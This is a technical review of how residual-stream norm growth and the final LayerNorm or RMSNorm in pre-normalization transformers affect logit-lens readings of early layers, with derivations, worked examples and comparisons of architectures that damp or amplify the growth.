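# Residual-stream norm growth and final layer normalization as confounds in early-layer decoding

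## The residual stream, normalization and reading a layer early

Present-day language models are transformers, neural networks that predict the next piece of a text by passing it through a stack of layers. The logit lens checks how far the prediction has developed at an intermediate layer. A researcher takes the model's internal state after that layer, treats it as if it had come out of the last layer, and reads off the probabilities for what comes next. In many models, early layers give nonsense and late layers give something close to the final answer. The usual explanation is that the state gradually turns toward the directions that represent output words. But the state also gets longer from layer to layer, and before the readout it is rescaled by a normalization step whose parameters were fitted only to last-layer states. Because length and direction change together, either could explain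 the improvement, and the logit lens results alone don't show which.

### A state that layers add to

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. An embedding matrix assigns each token a vector of d numbers. From there on the model keeps one vector for each token position, and every layer adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream and define it as the original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. Write h_0 for the embedding and h_l for the residual stream after layer l. Then

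h_(l+1) = h_l + F_l(h_l)

where F_l(h_l) is the update, the vector that the next layer adds. It has two parts. The attention sublayer brings in information from earlier positions in the text (which this notation leaves out), and the feed-forward sublayer works on each position separately.

No layer overwrites the stream. A layer can remove something only by adding its negative, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and attention heads do this. Applying the rule over and over, from layer l up to the last layer L, gives

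h_L = h_l + F_l(h_l) + F_(l+1)(h_(l+1)) + … + F_(L−1)(h_(L−1))

An early state is therefore one term in the sum that makes up the final state, so it is reasonable to try reading it with the same operations the model applies to the final state. However, the other terms may not be small.

### Pre-normalization and the two formulas

The original transformer normalized the residual stream after each addition. Most current models use pre-normalization, in which each sublayer reads a normalized copy of the stream and the stream itself stays unnormalized. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (Xiong, Yang and colleagues, 2020) compared the two designs because the older one was hard to train without a warm-up phase at a tiny learning rate. Without warm-up, a German-to-English translation model trained with the Adam optimizer scored 8.45 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference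 translations, compared with about 34 with warm-up. Models with pre-normalization reached comparable results without warm-up.

Pre-normalization does not limit the length of the residual stream. Kan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization*, describe pre-normalization as the standard and very large states as its known drawback. They also analyse a newer variant, used in the open models Olmo2, Gemma2 and Gemma3, which normalizes each sublayer's output as well as its input. The stream in this variant is still a running sum, but the size of each added term is better controlled.

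Since the stream leaves the last layer unnormalized, a pre-normalization model needs one more normalization right before it makes its prediction. This is the final normalization, and it comes in two common forms. LayerNorm takes a vector x with d coordinates, computes their mean μ and variance σ², and returns

LayerNorm(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

The symbol ⊙ means coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication. The gain γ and the bias β are learned vectors with one entry per coordinate, and the small constant ε prevents division by zero. In PyTorch's *Source code for torch.nn.modules.normalization*, every entry of γ starts at 1, every entry of β starts at 0, and ε defaults to 0.00001.

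Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed a simpler form. They suspected that LayerNorm owed its success to the rescaling and that subtracting the mean did little, so they dropped the subtraction. With the ε that implementations add, RMSNorm is

RMSNorm(x) = γ ⊙ x / √((1/d) Σ x_i² + ε)

RMSNorm has a gain and no bias. "Root Mean Square Layer Normalization" reports tests in which it matched LayerNorm in quality and cut running time by 7 to 64 percent, depending on the model. Llama 2 and other models use it.

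The vector x = (3, 1, −1, 1) illustrates the difference, with gain 1, bias 0 and ε ignored. Its mean is 1 and its variance is 2, so LayerNorm gives roughly (1.41, 0, −1.41, 0). RMSNorm divides by the root mean square, √3, and gives roughly (1.73, 0.58, −0.58, 0.58). The two outputs point in different directions, but both have length 2, the square root of the number of coordinates.

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains LayerNorm as two geometric steps. Centring projects the vector onto the hyperplane perpendicular to (1, 1, …, 1), and scaling then moves it onto a sphere of radius √d. The gain stretches the sphere into an ellipsoid, and the bias shifts its centre. Scaling removes the state's original length (ε aside), which matters a good deal for the logit lens.

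### From a state to probabilities

The last step is the unembedding, a matrix W_U with one row per token. Multiplying it by the normalized final state gives one score per token, the logit. The softmax function then turns the logits z into probabilities:

p(v) = exp(z_v) / Σ_w exp(z_w)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. In the largest GPT-2 model the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens and the stream has 1,600 coordinates, and the unembedding is simply the embedding matrix transposed.

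The logit lens applies the same two operations to an earlier state:

p_l = softmax(W_U Norm(h_l))

Here Norm is the model's final normalization, with the gain and bias learned for the last layer. The method requires no training, which is a large part of its appeal. *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition, as does *Variable-Width Transformers* (2026), which uses RMSNorm as the normalization.

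What the formula leaves out is clearest next to the full computation. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write the model's real output as a function of an intermediate state:

logits = W_U Norm(h_l + F_l(h_l) + … + F_(L−1)(h_(L−1)))

The logit lens shows what the model would output if the updates from all layers above l were zero. It doesn't show what those layers would do with the state, or whether they use the information the lens decodes. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026), which applies the lens to models that run the same layers repeatedly, makes this point about causation and pairs the lens readings with interventions on the states.

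The equivalence depends on pre-normalization. In the older design, each layer normalizes the stream after adding to it, so removing the later updates still leaves a chain of later normalizations. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) adapts the lens to Leela, a chess-playing network of the older type, by zeroing the later updates and keeping the later normalizations but removing their biases.

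### Where the lens came from

The method got its name from *interpreting GPT*, a forum post in which nostalgebraist (2020) decoded each state between the layers of the 48-layer GPT-2 model into the vocabulary. A commenter later pointed out that a paper on BERT, an earlier language model, had introduced essentially the same technique a few months before.

One set of plots shows the top guess at each layer. Very early layers sometimes give nonsense. Later layers give guesses of the right general kind, such as the right part of speech, and then better guesses. For a sentence that breaks off at "an aut", the middle layers complete the word as "autoreceptor" and later ones as "autoregressive", which is correct. Later guesses aren't always better. After "model with 175", the lens first gives "million" and then a comma, where the text has "billion".

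A second set of plots shows how the model's eventual top guess ranks at each layer. By the middle of the network, that token is usually near the top, if not first. One exception is a passage that repeats the phrase "when people say plasma", where "plasma" reaches the top only in the last few layers, although the model could have copied it from the earlier sentence.

The post also compares whole distributions using the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. After the first layer, the decoded distribution is already closer to the final output than to the input token, and it converges fairly smoothly from there. nostalgebraist had expected a gradual change from input to output and found this puzzling. An addendum softened the result by noting that the jump at the first layer is much smaller when measured against the input instead of the output, and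 that some rare tokens stay fairly easy to recover in later layers.

A network could compute the same function while rotating its state at every layer, and the logit lens would then return meaningless output. nostalgebraist argued that the lens works because layers that only add to a stream have no particular reason to change its coordinates. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, also favours many small changes over a few big ones. This plausibly explains why the state's direction stays readable, but it doesn't account for changes in the state's length.

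Length comes up only in a remark for specialists, where nostalgebraist noted that the plotted activations were "after layer norm, but before the learned point-wise transformation". Taken literally, this means the original plots centred and rescaled each state but left out the gain and bias, while the definition now in use includes both. Without gain and bias, every LayerNorm in the network is the same function, so it doesn't matter which one produced the activations. A reply in the comments gives the length of the rescaled states as 1, but by the formula above it is √1600, or 40. The slip is harmless there, though the next part shows that a factor of 40 in the logits would matter.

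Elhage and colleagues also set normalization aside, arguing that it can be merged into the neighbouring weights "up to a variable scaling". That's fair for their purposes, but the variable scaling is what's in doubt in comparisons between layers.

The logit lens worked poorly on several other models. Belrose and colleagues found that it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 on GPT-Neo-2.7B, and that on BLOOM and OPT-125M its top prediction was often the input token in more than half the layers. They attributed much of this to features being represented differently at different depths, and trained a correction for each layer. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) also explain the problem in terms of direction in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which discusses a newer refinement called the Jacobian lens. They say the logit lens assumes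 the same coordinates in all layers.

### Three things "late alignment" can mean

Researchers often summarize such findings by saying that the state aligns with the output late in the network. This can mean at least three different measurements, and scale affects them differently.

The weakest claim is that the right token, or the model's eventual choice, ranks first among the logits. Multiplying every logit by the same positive number preserves their order, so a scale error in the decoding can't change a rank by itself unless the logits include a constant term, such as the one LayerNorm's bias produces. That term doesn't scale with the rest, so a scale error changes its relative weight. A 2026 forum post, *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, found another problem with ranks in GPT-2 small. The final readout adds the same bias to the logits at every layer, and that bias favours common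 tokens (its correlation with log frequency was 0.66). After the earliest layer tested, the logit lens put the model's eventual top token at a median rank of 43, but at 910 once the bias was subtracted. A good part of the lens's apparent early success therefore came from a constant that doesn't depend on the state.

Probability is a stricter test, and it depends directly on scale. If three tokens have logits 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives the first a probability of 0.67. Tripling the logits raises that to 0.95, and dividing them by three lowers it to 0.45. Neither change affects the order of the tokens or the direction of the state. Entropy (how spread out the distribution is) and KL divergence also depend on scale because they are computed from the probabilities. Rising probability across layers could therefore mean that the state is turning toward the right token, or only that the logits are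 getting larger.

The two measures can also diverge in practice. Curth and colleagues gave models short family stories that end just before a word such as "daughter", and tracked both the top token and the total probability on family words. In every model they tested, family words became decodable with high probability about two-thirds of the way up. In almost all of them, that probability then dipped in the final layers while entropy rose. In one model, Phi-4-Reasoning, the ranking also got worse. On the hardest stories, the right answer was the top token up to 50 percent of the time at intermediate layers but 10 percent at the last, where a blank line to fill in often ranked higher. Curth and colleagues suspect that this is partly because they didn't use the prompt format the model was trained on. *Variable-Width Transformers* reports the more familiar pattern, in which probability concentrates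 on the target token in the final layers.

The third measurement compares vectors instead of probabilities. It takes the cosine between h_l and either the final state h_L or a token's row in the unembedding. The cosine is the dot product divided by both lengths, so rescaling either vector doesn't change it. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For a single pair of vectors, it measures only direction. But h_L contains h_l as a term, so their cosine also depends on how large the later updates are compared with h_l. Growth in the stream can therefore make the cosine rise across layers even if no layer moves the state toward the output in particular. The cosine with a token's row avoids that problem, but it ignores the gain and the differing lengths of the rows. Both affect the logits, so the token with the highest cosine may not have the highest logit.

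The claim that late layers align with the output raises two questions. Does the growth of the stream's norm distort the logit lens's reading of an early state? And when the reading improves in the late layers, has the state changed direction toward the output by more than norm growth alone would produce?

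## How fast the residual stream grows, and why

In most pre-normalization models, the norm of the residual stream grows from layer to layer. In the middle of GPT2-XL, the largest GPT-2 model, it grows by a nearly constant 4.5 percent per layer. The norm tends to grow because each layer adds its output to the stream. The constant percentage is harder to explain, because each layer's input is a normalized copy of the stream, which doesn't preserve the stream's norm.

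### Measured growth

The most detailed measurements date from 2023 and use dozens of prompts. GPT-4 wrote most of the prompts to resemble GPT-2's training text, and people wrote a few by hand. The measurements cover the norm of the residual stream at every layer, for every token position except the first. From layer 5 to layer 41 of GPT2-XL's 48 layers, the growth factor g averages about 1.045 per layer, so the norm becomes about 4.9 times as large over those 36 layers. The norms form a nearly straight line on a logarithmic scale, which means the growth is close to exponential. The factor is much higher in the first few layers, and the fitted range excludes the last ones, so 1.045 describes only the middle of the network.

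Some plots show the standard deviation of the coordinates instead of the norm. For a state with mean zero the two carry the same information, since the norm is the standard deviation times √d, or 40 times in GPT2-XL. The software behind these measurements rewrites the weights so that the mean is zero, which leaves the model's output unchanged. (Some other software stores the last state only after the final normalization, which makes the last point on a norm plot misleading.)

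The norm grows exponentially with depth in many models, but not all. In the smallest models, GPT2-small and distilgpt2, it grows faster than exponentially, so the growth factor rises with depth. The standard deviation in GPT2-small goes from about 2 at the first layer to nearly 16 at the twelfth, an average increase of about 21 percent per layer. Larger GPT-2 models and Meta's OPT models have long stretches of steady exponential growth. EleutherAI's models vary more, and in some of them the norm falls in the later layers.

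The first token in each GPT2-XL prompt was an end-of-text marker. Its residual-stream norm grows very fast in the early layers, levels off far above the norms of ordinary tokens, and shrinks after about layer 35. Padding tokens, which fill out short prompts, follow similar curves. Both curves probably have this shape because the states at these positions hardly vary. The first token can attend only to itself, so its state is the same in every prompt that starts with the same marker, and training can fit the weights to its exact size at each layer. Outlier coordinates, covered in a later section, also inflate norms at such positions. An average that includes the first position can therefore badly misstate growth at ordinary positions.

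Newer studies show the same general pattern. Franke, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2025), in *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformers*, tracked the norm of each layer's input in a 24-layer GPT-style model with 0.5 billion parameters as it trained on 10 billion tokens. Deeper layers came to have inputs with larger norms, and Franke and colleagues describe the growth with depth as exponential. Srivastava and Kanan (2026), in *LayerRoPE*, write that norms often grow by several orders of magnitude between the embedding and the last layers. GPT2-XL's 4.9-fold rise is small by comparison. But the best evidence for constant percentage growth per layer still comes from the middle layers of the GPT-2 and OPT models.

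### What addition alone predicts

Write h for the stream before a layer and u for the layer's update. The new squared norm is

‖h + u‖² = ‖h‖² + 2 h·u + ‖u‖²

In words, it is the old squared norm, plus twice the inner product of state and update, plus the squared norm of the update. Let r be the length of the update relative to the stream, ‖u‖/‖h‖, and let c be the cosine between them. Dividing by ‖h‖² gives the growth factor:

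g² = 1 + 2rc + r²

An update at right angles to the stream has c = 0 and always makes the stream longer. The stream gets shorter only if the update points against it strongly enough, with c below −r/2. Unrelated vectors with hundreds of coordinates are nearly orthogonal, so shrinking the stream requires updates that systematically oppose it. Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, conclude from this that addition has a built-in bias toward growth.

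The formula implies that a growth factor of 1.045 in GPT2-XL requires an update about 30 percent as long as the stream if the update is orthogonal to it, about 13 percent if their cosine is 0.3, and 4.5 percent if the update points exactly along the stream. The attention and feed-forward outputs in GPT2-XL are too short for orthogonal addition to produce the measured growth, so they must point partly along the stream. The orthogonal-update model is therefore a baseline for this network but doesn't describe it accurately.

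The norm's growth over many layers depends on how the update length changes with depth. In Figliolia and Millidge's simplest case, the stream starts with length 1 and every layer adds an orthogonal vector of length 1, so the norm after l layers is √(1 + l). The per-layer growth factor falls from 1.41 at the first layer to about 1.05 at layer 10 and 1.012 at layer 41. Franke and colleagues get the same square-root growth from independent random updates, whose inner products average zero.

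The table compares three cases, where a is the starting norm and b is a constant update length. The last column gives the upper limit on growth between layers 5 and 41 if the same rule holds from the first layer on.

| Updates | Norm after l layers | Growth factor | Limit on growth, layers 5 to 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant length, orthogonal to the stream | √(a² + l b²) | Falls toward 1 | 2.9-fold |
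| Constant length, parallel to the stream | a + l b | Falls toward 1 | 8.2-fold |
| Fixed fraction r of the norm, orthogonal | a (1 + r²)^(l/2) | Constant | None |

GPT2-XL's residual-stream norm rises 4.9-fold, which is too much for updates of constant length orthogonal to the stream. Constant-length updates parallel to the stream could produce this rise, but the growth factor per layer would then fall from about 1.11 just after layer 5 to about 1.02 at layer 41. The measured factor stays near 1.045 throughout, so the updates must get longer roughly in proportion to the stream's norm.

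*Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same identity and reports exponential growth across several models, but its derivation contains a mistake. For updates roughly aligned with the stream, it gives a growth factor of √(1 + r²), which leaves out the inner product and is the factor for orthogonal updates. The factor for aligned updates is 1 + r. The paper also reports that the norm in Llama-3.2-1B rises from 9.26 to 941.86 by layer 31, but the model has only 16 layers, so the figures can't serve as a growth rate per layer.

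### Why updates that keep pace are puzzling

Proportional updates would be easy to explain if layers read the stream directly, without normalizing it first. Ji, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2026), in *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers*, analyse a transformer with no normalization, in which the variance of each update is a fixed multiple of the variance of its input. Each layer therefore multiplies the stream's variance by a constant greater than 1, so the variance grows exponentially. They offer this as a reason to normalize and don't use it to predict how trained, normalized models behave.

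Pre-normalization removes that feedback. Doubling the length of h leaves the normalized copy unchanged apart from the effect of ε, so the layer adds the same update, which is now half as large relative to the stream. Suppose two tokens have states that point the same way, with norms 10 and 100, and a layer adds an orthogonal update of length 5 to both. The shorter state turns by about 27 degrees and the longer one by about 3. Figliolia and Millidge stress that a layer can match its update to the length of the stream only on average over tokens, because normalization removes each state's length from the layer's input.

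If all layers responded similarly to normalized inputs, update lengths would stay about constant. The norm would then grow roughly as the square root of depth, or linearly if the updates kept pointing along the stream. *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models* (Sun et al., 2025) shows that, under its assumptions, the stream's variance grows at least linearly with depth (so its norm grows at least as the square root) and at most exponentially. These bounds are too loose to predict the growth curve of a given trained model.

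The "curse" in the title is that late layers may contribute little. If the stream outgrows the updates, a late layer passes on nearly the same state it received. This applies only partly to GPT2-XL, because its feed-forward outputs grow as fast as the stream, while its attention outputs start to grow more slowly than the stream at about layer 30.

### Larger weights or a hidden property

Later layers in GPT2-XL write updates with larger norms from inputs of the same norm. The 2023 work discusses two explanations. The simpler one is that later layers have larger weights or gains, so the growth is fixed by the parameters. The other is that some property of the state survives normalization and increases with depth. That property might be the number of features (distinct pieces of information) in the state, if layers write more when more features are present.

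A toy example shows how the number of features in a vector could affect the length of the output, even when the input length is fixed. The vectors ½(−1, 1, −1, 1) and ½(−1, 1, 1, 1) both have length 1. One detector responds to the alternating pattern, and another responds when the third coordinate exceeds the first. The first vector activates only the alternation detector, and the second activates both. If the detector values then pass through a steep sigmoid, which squashes every number into the range from 0 to 1, the outputs are about (1, 0.5) and (1, 1), with lengths 1.12 and 1.41. The effect depends heavily on the nonlinearity. With ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, the vector with one feature gives the longer output, by 200 to 141 at the scale used in the example. GPT-2 uses GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU, so it is far from clear that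 more features would mean longer updates.

Random inputs can help separate the explanations. A random vector has no more features at layer 40 than at layer 10. If the outputs still grow with depth when every layer receives the same kind of random vector, the weights must be causing the growth.

For attention, the test uses the matrix that determines what each head writes once its attention pattern is fixed. This matrix is the product of the head's value and output weights, and GPT2-XL has 25 heads per layer. The Frobenius norm of a matrix, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, equals the root-mean-square length of the matrix's output for random inputs whose coordinates are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. Comparing Frobenius norms across layers is therefore equivalent to a random-input test. These norms grow at about the same rate as the actual attention outputs. The attention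 biases matter little until the last layers.

The growth rates agree, but for a random vector the summed output of all 25 heads is about five times as long as the real attention output. The test does not account for where the heads attend, and they may put much of their attention on the first token, whose contribution could be small. Real states may also differ from random vectors in ways that affect the heads' output.

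The feed-forward test passes normalized random vectors through each layer's feed-forward sublayer. Between layers 30 and 43, the norms of the outputs grow at the same rate as those for real inputs, which again suggests that the growth comes from the weights. As with attention, the random vectors produce outputs with much larger norms than real inputs do. But the norms of the weight matrices and biases don't grow at anywhere near 4.5 percent per layer, so the growth isn't simply due to larger parameters.

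The hidden neurons partly explain the growth. A GELU neuron outputs little unless its input is positive, and the share of neurons with positive input rises exponentially from layer 5 to about layer 20. The share also rises for random vectors, so the rise comes from the weights, though their overall size doesn't reveal it. Random vectors activate about four times as many neurons as real states do, which helps explain why the outputs for random vectors are too long. But the rise in active neurons and the matching output growth occur in different parts of the network, and neither finding covers layers 20 to 30.

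Given these results, the weights are probably the source of much of the growth. But real states could also have the hidden property. To rule that out, a test on random inputs would have to reproduce both the length of the real updates and their rate of growth.

### The learned gains

The normalization before each sublayer has a learned gain separate from that of the final normalization. Multiplying every entry of this gain by k makes an attention sublayer's output k times as long if the attention pattern stays the same. In the feed-forward sublayers of Llama-style models, which multiply two functions of the input together, the output can grow by a factor of nearly k². The software used in the GPT2-XL tests merges each gain into the matrices that follow it, so the growth in the attention weights may partly or wholly be growth in the gains.

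The gains are a plausible source of the growth because training code often exempts them from weight decay, so they can lengthen updates without penalty. Franke and colleagues consider the gains the likely source in their model for this reason. In that model, both the gains and the norm increase with depth, although Franke and colleagues call the correlation slight.

Srivastava and Kanan examined gains in 16 language models from nine families. In Llama 2 7B, the gains before the feed-forward sublayers rise almost steadily with depth. About 99 percent of the coordinates follow nearly the same curve, so one number per layer describes most of the change. Many of the other models show a similar pattern, but Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 7B don't, and in Phi-2 the trend in size is unclear. The gains before the attention sublayers show no clear trend in any of the pre-normalization models. If attention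 outputs grow in those models as they do in GPT2-XL, something other than the gains must cause that growth.

Srivastava and Kanan interpret the pattern as an encoding of depth, in which the size and direction of the gain identify the layer. The trend they found would also appear if later layers needed longer updates to have any effect on a longer stream. Measuring trained gains can't distinguish between these explanations.

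### Does growth take the place of deletion?

A 2023 proposal is that training favours longer updates in later layers because a layer can overshadow old content more easily than it can delete it.

To delete a vector v from the stream, a layer has to add −v. But layer normalization divides the stream by its scale s before the layer reads it, so v arrives as v/s. With fixed weights, the layer can multiply this by a constant −k and write −(k/s)v, which removes v exactly only when s equals k. If s is 20 percent larger than k, about 17 percent of v remains. If s is 20 percent smaller, the layer overshoots and leaves −25 percent of v. Overshadowing v works without matching k to s, because each layer writes somewhat longer updates than the one before, and everything older becomes a smaller share of the total.

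GPT2-XL's norm falls at the first token and the padding tokens, which fits this account. The scale of these tokens is predictable, so cancellation should work well there.

The rate of growth fits this idea less well. At 4.5 percent per layer, old content takes about 16 layers to lose half its relative size, and after the 36 layers from layer 5 to layer 41 it still has about a fifth. Everything in the stream fades at this rate, including information that later layers need, unless some layer amplifies it. Franke and colleagues describe a stronger version of the idea. To overwrite the sum of L independent unit updates, a layer has to write a vector about as long as the sum, or √L. An orthogonal update that long would raise the norm by 41 percent in one layer, far more than the 4.5 percent in GPT2-XL, so GPT2-XL's growth supports at most a slow fading of old content.

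The EleutherAI models whose norms fall are a more serious problem for the hypothesis. By the squared-norm identity, the norm can fall only if the updates point against the stream. These models must therefore be doing substantial cancellation at ordinary positions, where it should be hard under the hypothesis. Its proposers suggested that these models may predict the normalization scale well enough to cancel accurately. If so, the difficulty of deletion explains norm growth in other models only if their scales are harder to predict. Comparing how much the scale varies between tokens in models with growing and shrinking norms would test this.

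Architecture may account for some of the difference. Based on Pythia's model card, the 2023 work treats Pythia, one of EleutherAI's model families, as having the same architecture as OPT. But Srivastava and Kanan class Pythia 2.8B among models that run attention and feed-forward sublayers in parallel, whereas OPT runs them one after the other. The models were also trained with different weight decay, 0.01 for Pythia and 0.1 for OPT, so the comparison can't isolate a single cause.

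The weight tests show how growth could come about. They don't bear on its purpose, and the proposers themselves called overshadowing a guess.

### Designs that damp or amplify the growth

Several designs from 2025 and 2026 deliberately change the growth, so they can help test whether a model needs it. LayerNorm Scaling, the remedy proposed by Sun and colleagues, multiplies the normalized input of layer l by 1/√l. If unit updates shrank by the same factor and were orthogonal to the stream, the update at layer l would add 1/l to the squared norm. A stream starting at norm 1 would then reach about 2.3 after 48 layers, compared with 7 if the unit updates stayed constant.

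The measured effect is smaller. In Srivastava and Kanan's 1.3-billion-parameter models, the variance at the last layer is about 3.5 times as large under ordinary pre-normalization as under LayerNorm Scaling, so the norm is about 1.9 times as large. They also found that the learned gains largely undo the fixed scaling. At that size, average accuracy on eight tasks rose from 48.0 to 50.9 percent with LayerNorm Scaling, but Franke and colleagues found no improvement over their baseline in a 0.5-billion-parameter model.

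Under output normalization, the output gain sets the length of each update, regardless of the sublayer's weights. If these gains were equal and the updates orthogonal, the residual stream's norm would grow with the square root of depth. In practice, the gains can make it grow faster. Srivastava and Kanan found that in Gemma 2 9B and GLM-4 9B, which normalize both inputs and outputs, the output gains of the feed-forward sublayers rise almost steadily with depth. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a 52-layer model with 501 billion parameters whose output gains start at one over the square root of the number of layers, or about 0.14. This keeps growth small early in training, but training can change the gains later.

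Figliolia and Millidge's norm-agnostic design controls growth more tightly. It stores the direction of the stream and its norm separately, and each layer works only on the direction. In their first attempt they multiplied every update by the current norm. Early in training the updates pointed largely along the stream, so each layer multiplied its length by a factor above 1, and the resulting exponential growth made training unstable. The final version removes the part of each update that is parallel to the stream and rescales the rest. The growth factor is then exactly

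g = √(1 + α²m²)

where α is a learned number for each layer and m is a gate between 0 and 1 that depends on the state. Setting α to 1/√l at the start of training gives square-root growth when the gate is fully open.

With 18 layers, the norm in this design was about 120 times smaller than in an ordinary model of the same size. Training loss was lower at all five depths tested, from 18 to 40 layers, and the advantage was largest in the deepest models. These models therefore don't need a large residual-stream norm. This doesn't refute the overshadowing hypothesis, because the design makes updates proportional to the norm, so new content can overshadow old content whether the norm is large or small.

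LayerRoPE, Srivastava and Kanan's own design, increases the growth. It replaces each layer's separate gains with a few shared vectors, which it scales and rotates according to depth. It applies these gains to sublayer outputs as well as inputs. In the main experiments, the scaling starts proportional to 1/√l, as in LayerNorm Scaling, but its exponent is learned. The trained models shrink each sublayer's input and amplify its output. At 1.3 billion parameters, the final variance of the residual stream was 4 times that of ordinary pre-normalization, so the norm was twice as large. When Srivastava and Kanan added LayerRoPE to a model that also normalizes its sublayer outputs, the variance was 94 times as large.

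The larger residual-stream norm did no visible harm. LayerRoPE had the lowest loss at every model size compared, and it matched the 1.3-billion-parameter baseline with an estimated 3.4 times less computing power. The growth was more extreme in a looped model, which applies the same layers repeatedly. Its state reached a norm of around a billion with LayerRoPE, compared with about a thousand without it, but the model still did better on validation text with LayerRoPE.

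One design cut the norm by a factor of about 120 and another doubled it, and both improved on their baselines. The experiments differ too much to compare directly, but they are evidence against the view that a large norm is harmful in itself. Both designs also change how strongly each layer writes to the residual stream, which more plausibly explains the improvements.

Beam's depth-scaled residual connection shows most clearly how little the absolute norm can mean. After n sublayers it divides the sum of their outputs by √n. Reflection computes this step by step, with x_n for the rescaled stream and y_n for the output of sublayer n:

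x_n = √((n − 1)/n) x_(n−1) + y_n/√n

If the outputs have equal length and are orthogonal, the norm of x_n stays constant. Dividing the whole stream by √n doesn't change its direction, so the next RMSNorm returns the same vector, apart from the effect of ε. With the same weights, the model therefore makes the same predictions with or without this rescaling, although the norm grows only without it. The rescaling also preserves the length of each update relative to the stream it joins and the angle between them.

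## What the final normalization does to an early state

The standard logit lens divides each state by that state's own scale before decoding it. Two states that point the same way therefore produce the same token probabilities, even if one is ten times as long as the other, so norm growth alone can't make the lens's output sharper. The final normalization can still distort an early state because it also applies a gain and, in LayerNorm models, a bias, which were fitted during training only to last-layer states.

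One formula covers LayerNorm and RMSNorm. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, write it essentially as

Norm(h) = γ ⊙ P h / σ(h) + β

Here P subtracts the mean from every coordinate, and the scale σ(h) is the root mean square of the centred state, with ε added under the root. The normalization centres an early state, divides it by σ(h), multiplies it by the gain and adds the bias β, in that order. In RMSNorm, P leaves the state unchanged and β is zero.

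### Centring

The state (3, 1, 1, 1) has a mean of 1.5, so centring turns it into (1.5, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5). Centring removes about 1/d of the squared length of a random vector with d coordinates, which is negligible in a model with 1,600 coordinates. An early state could have a much larger mean, but the lens still discards nothing the model could have used, because every sublayer in a LayerNorm model centres its own input.

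Unlike LayerNorm, RMSNorm does not subtract the mean. With gain 1, RMSNorm turns (3, 1, 1, 1) into about (1.73, 0.58, 0.58, 0.58), while LayerNorm gives (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58). Adding 10 to every coordinate changes the RMSNorm output to about (1.13, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95) but leaves the LayerNorm output unchanged. An offset shared by all coordinates can therefore affect the decoding of an early state in an RMSNorm model.

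### Why a longer state gives the same output

Let c be any positive number and ignore ε for now. Multiplying h by c multiplies its mean by c, so P(c h) = c P h. The root mean square grows by the same factor:

√((1/d) Σ (c x_i)²) = c √((1/d) Σ x_i²)

It follows that σ(c h) = c σ(h), and the two factors cancel:

Norm(c h) = γ ⊙ c P h / (c σ(h)) + β = Norm(h)

Zhang and Sennrich proved the RMSNorm case from the same property of the root mean square. The result also holds with a bias, because the layer adds the bias after the division. It fails for negative c, which reverses the normalized state.

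The states (3, 1, 1, 1) and (30, 10, 10, 10) illustrate the cancellation. Their root mean squares are about 1.73 and 17.3, so RMSNorm with gain 1 turns both into about (1.73, 0.58, 0.58, 0.58). Every later step is the same, so both states produce the same logits, ranks, probabilities and entropy.

For an RMSNorm model, the logit of token t with unembedding row w_t works out to

z_t = √d · ‖γ ⊙ w_t‖ · cos θ_t

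where θ_t is the angle between the state and the vector γ ⊙ w_t. The first two factors are the same at every layer, so only the angle can change. LayerNorm models follow the same formula with the centred state in place of h and a constant w_t·β added. If a token's probability under the logit lens rises from one layer to the next, some of these angles must have changed.

Real layers add updates to the state rather than multiplying it by a constant, and these updates usually change its direction as well as its length. The proof rules out length alone as a cause, but it doesn't show how much of the change in direction would have happened with any updates of that size.

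Norm growth can even make the lens less confident. Suppose an early layer writes a component that favours one token, and later layers neither strengthen nor remove it. Its contribution to the logit is inversely proportional to σ(h), so it shrinks as the stream grows. If the later updates didn't change any token's score before division by σ(h), the lens's probabilities would become flatter with depth.

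Dividing by the state's own scale can also make an early state yield a confident prediction even if it holds little information about the next token. The division gives a short early state the same length as a final state, and the final gain and unembedding then turn it into logits with a strength learned for final states. Decoding methods that skip the division or use the last layer's scale instead behave differently, and a later section covers them.

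Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, extracted vectors for 171 emotion words from Gemma-2-27B by averaging its states over stories about each emotion and subtracting the overall average. When these vectors were decoded with the final normalization, the median rank of an emotion's own word improved from about 23,700 at layer 22 to 5,400 at layer 23, out of 256,000 tokens. The average norm of the model's states grows about 46-fold over the whole network, but the final normalization removes differences in length, so the jump must come from a change in the vectors' direction relative to the output tokens.

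### When epsilon matters

With ε included, the normalized state is shorter than it would otherwise be by the factor

1 / √(1 + ε/m²)

where m is the root mean square of the state (after centring, in LayerNorm). The effect depends on how m compares with the square root of ε, which is about 0.003 for PyTorch's default LayerNorm setting of 0.00001. In GPT2-small, m is about 2 after the first layer, so ε shortens the output by roughly one part in a million. To shorten it by 10 percent, m would have to fall to about 0.0065.

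States that short could occur in a model that keeps the whole stream small or has tiny embedding entries. Even a state of total length 1 spread over 1,600 coordinates loses only 0.8 percent. As a state shrinks to zero, RMSNorm's output also goes to zero and every token becomes equally likely. LayerNorm's output goes to its bias β, and the token probabilities become those that β alone would give.

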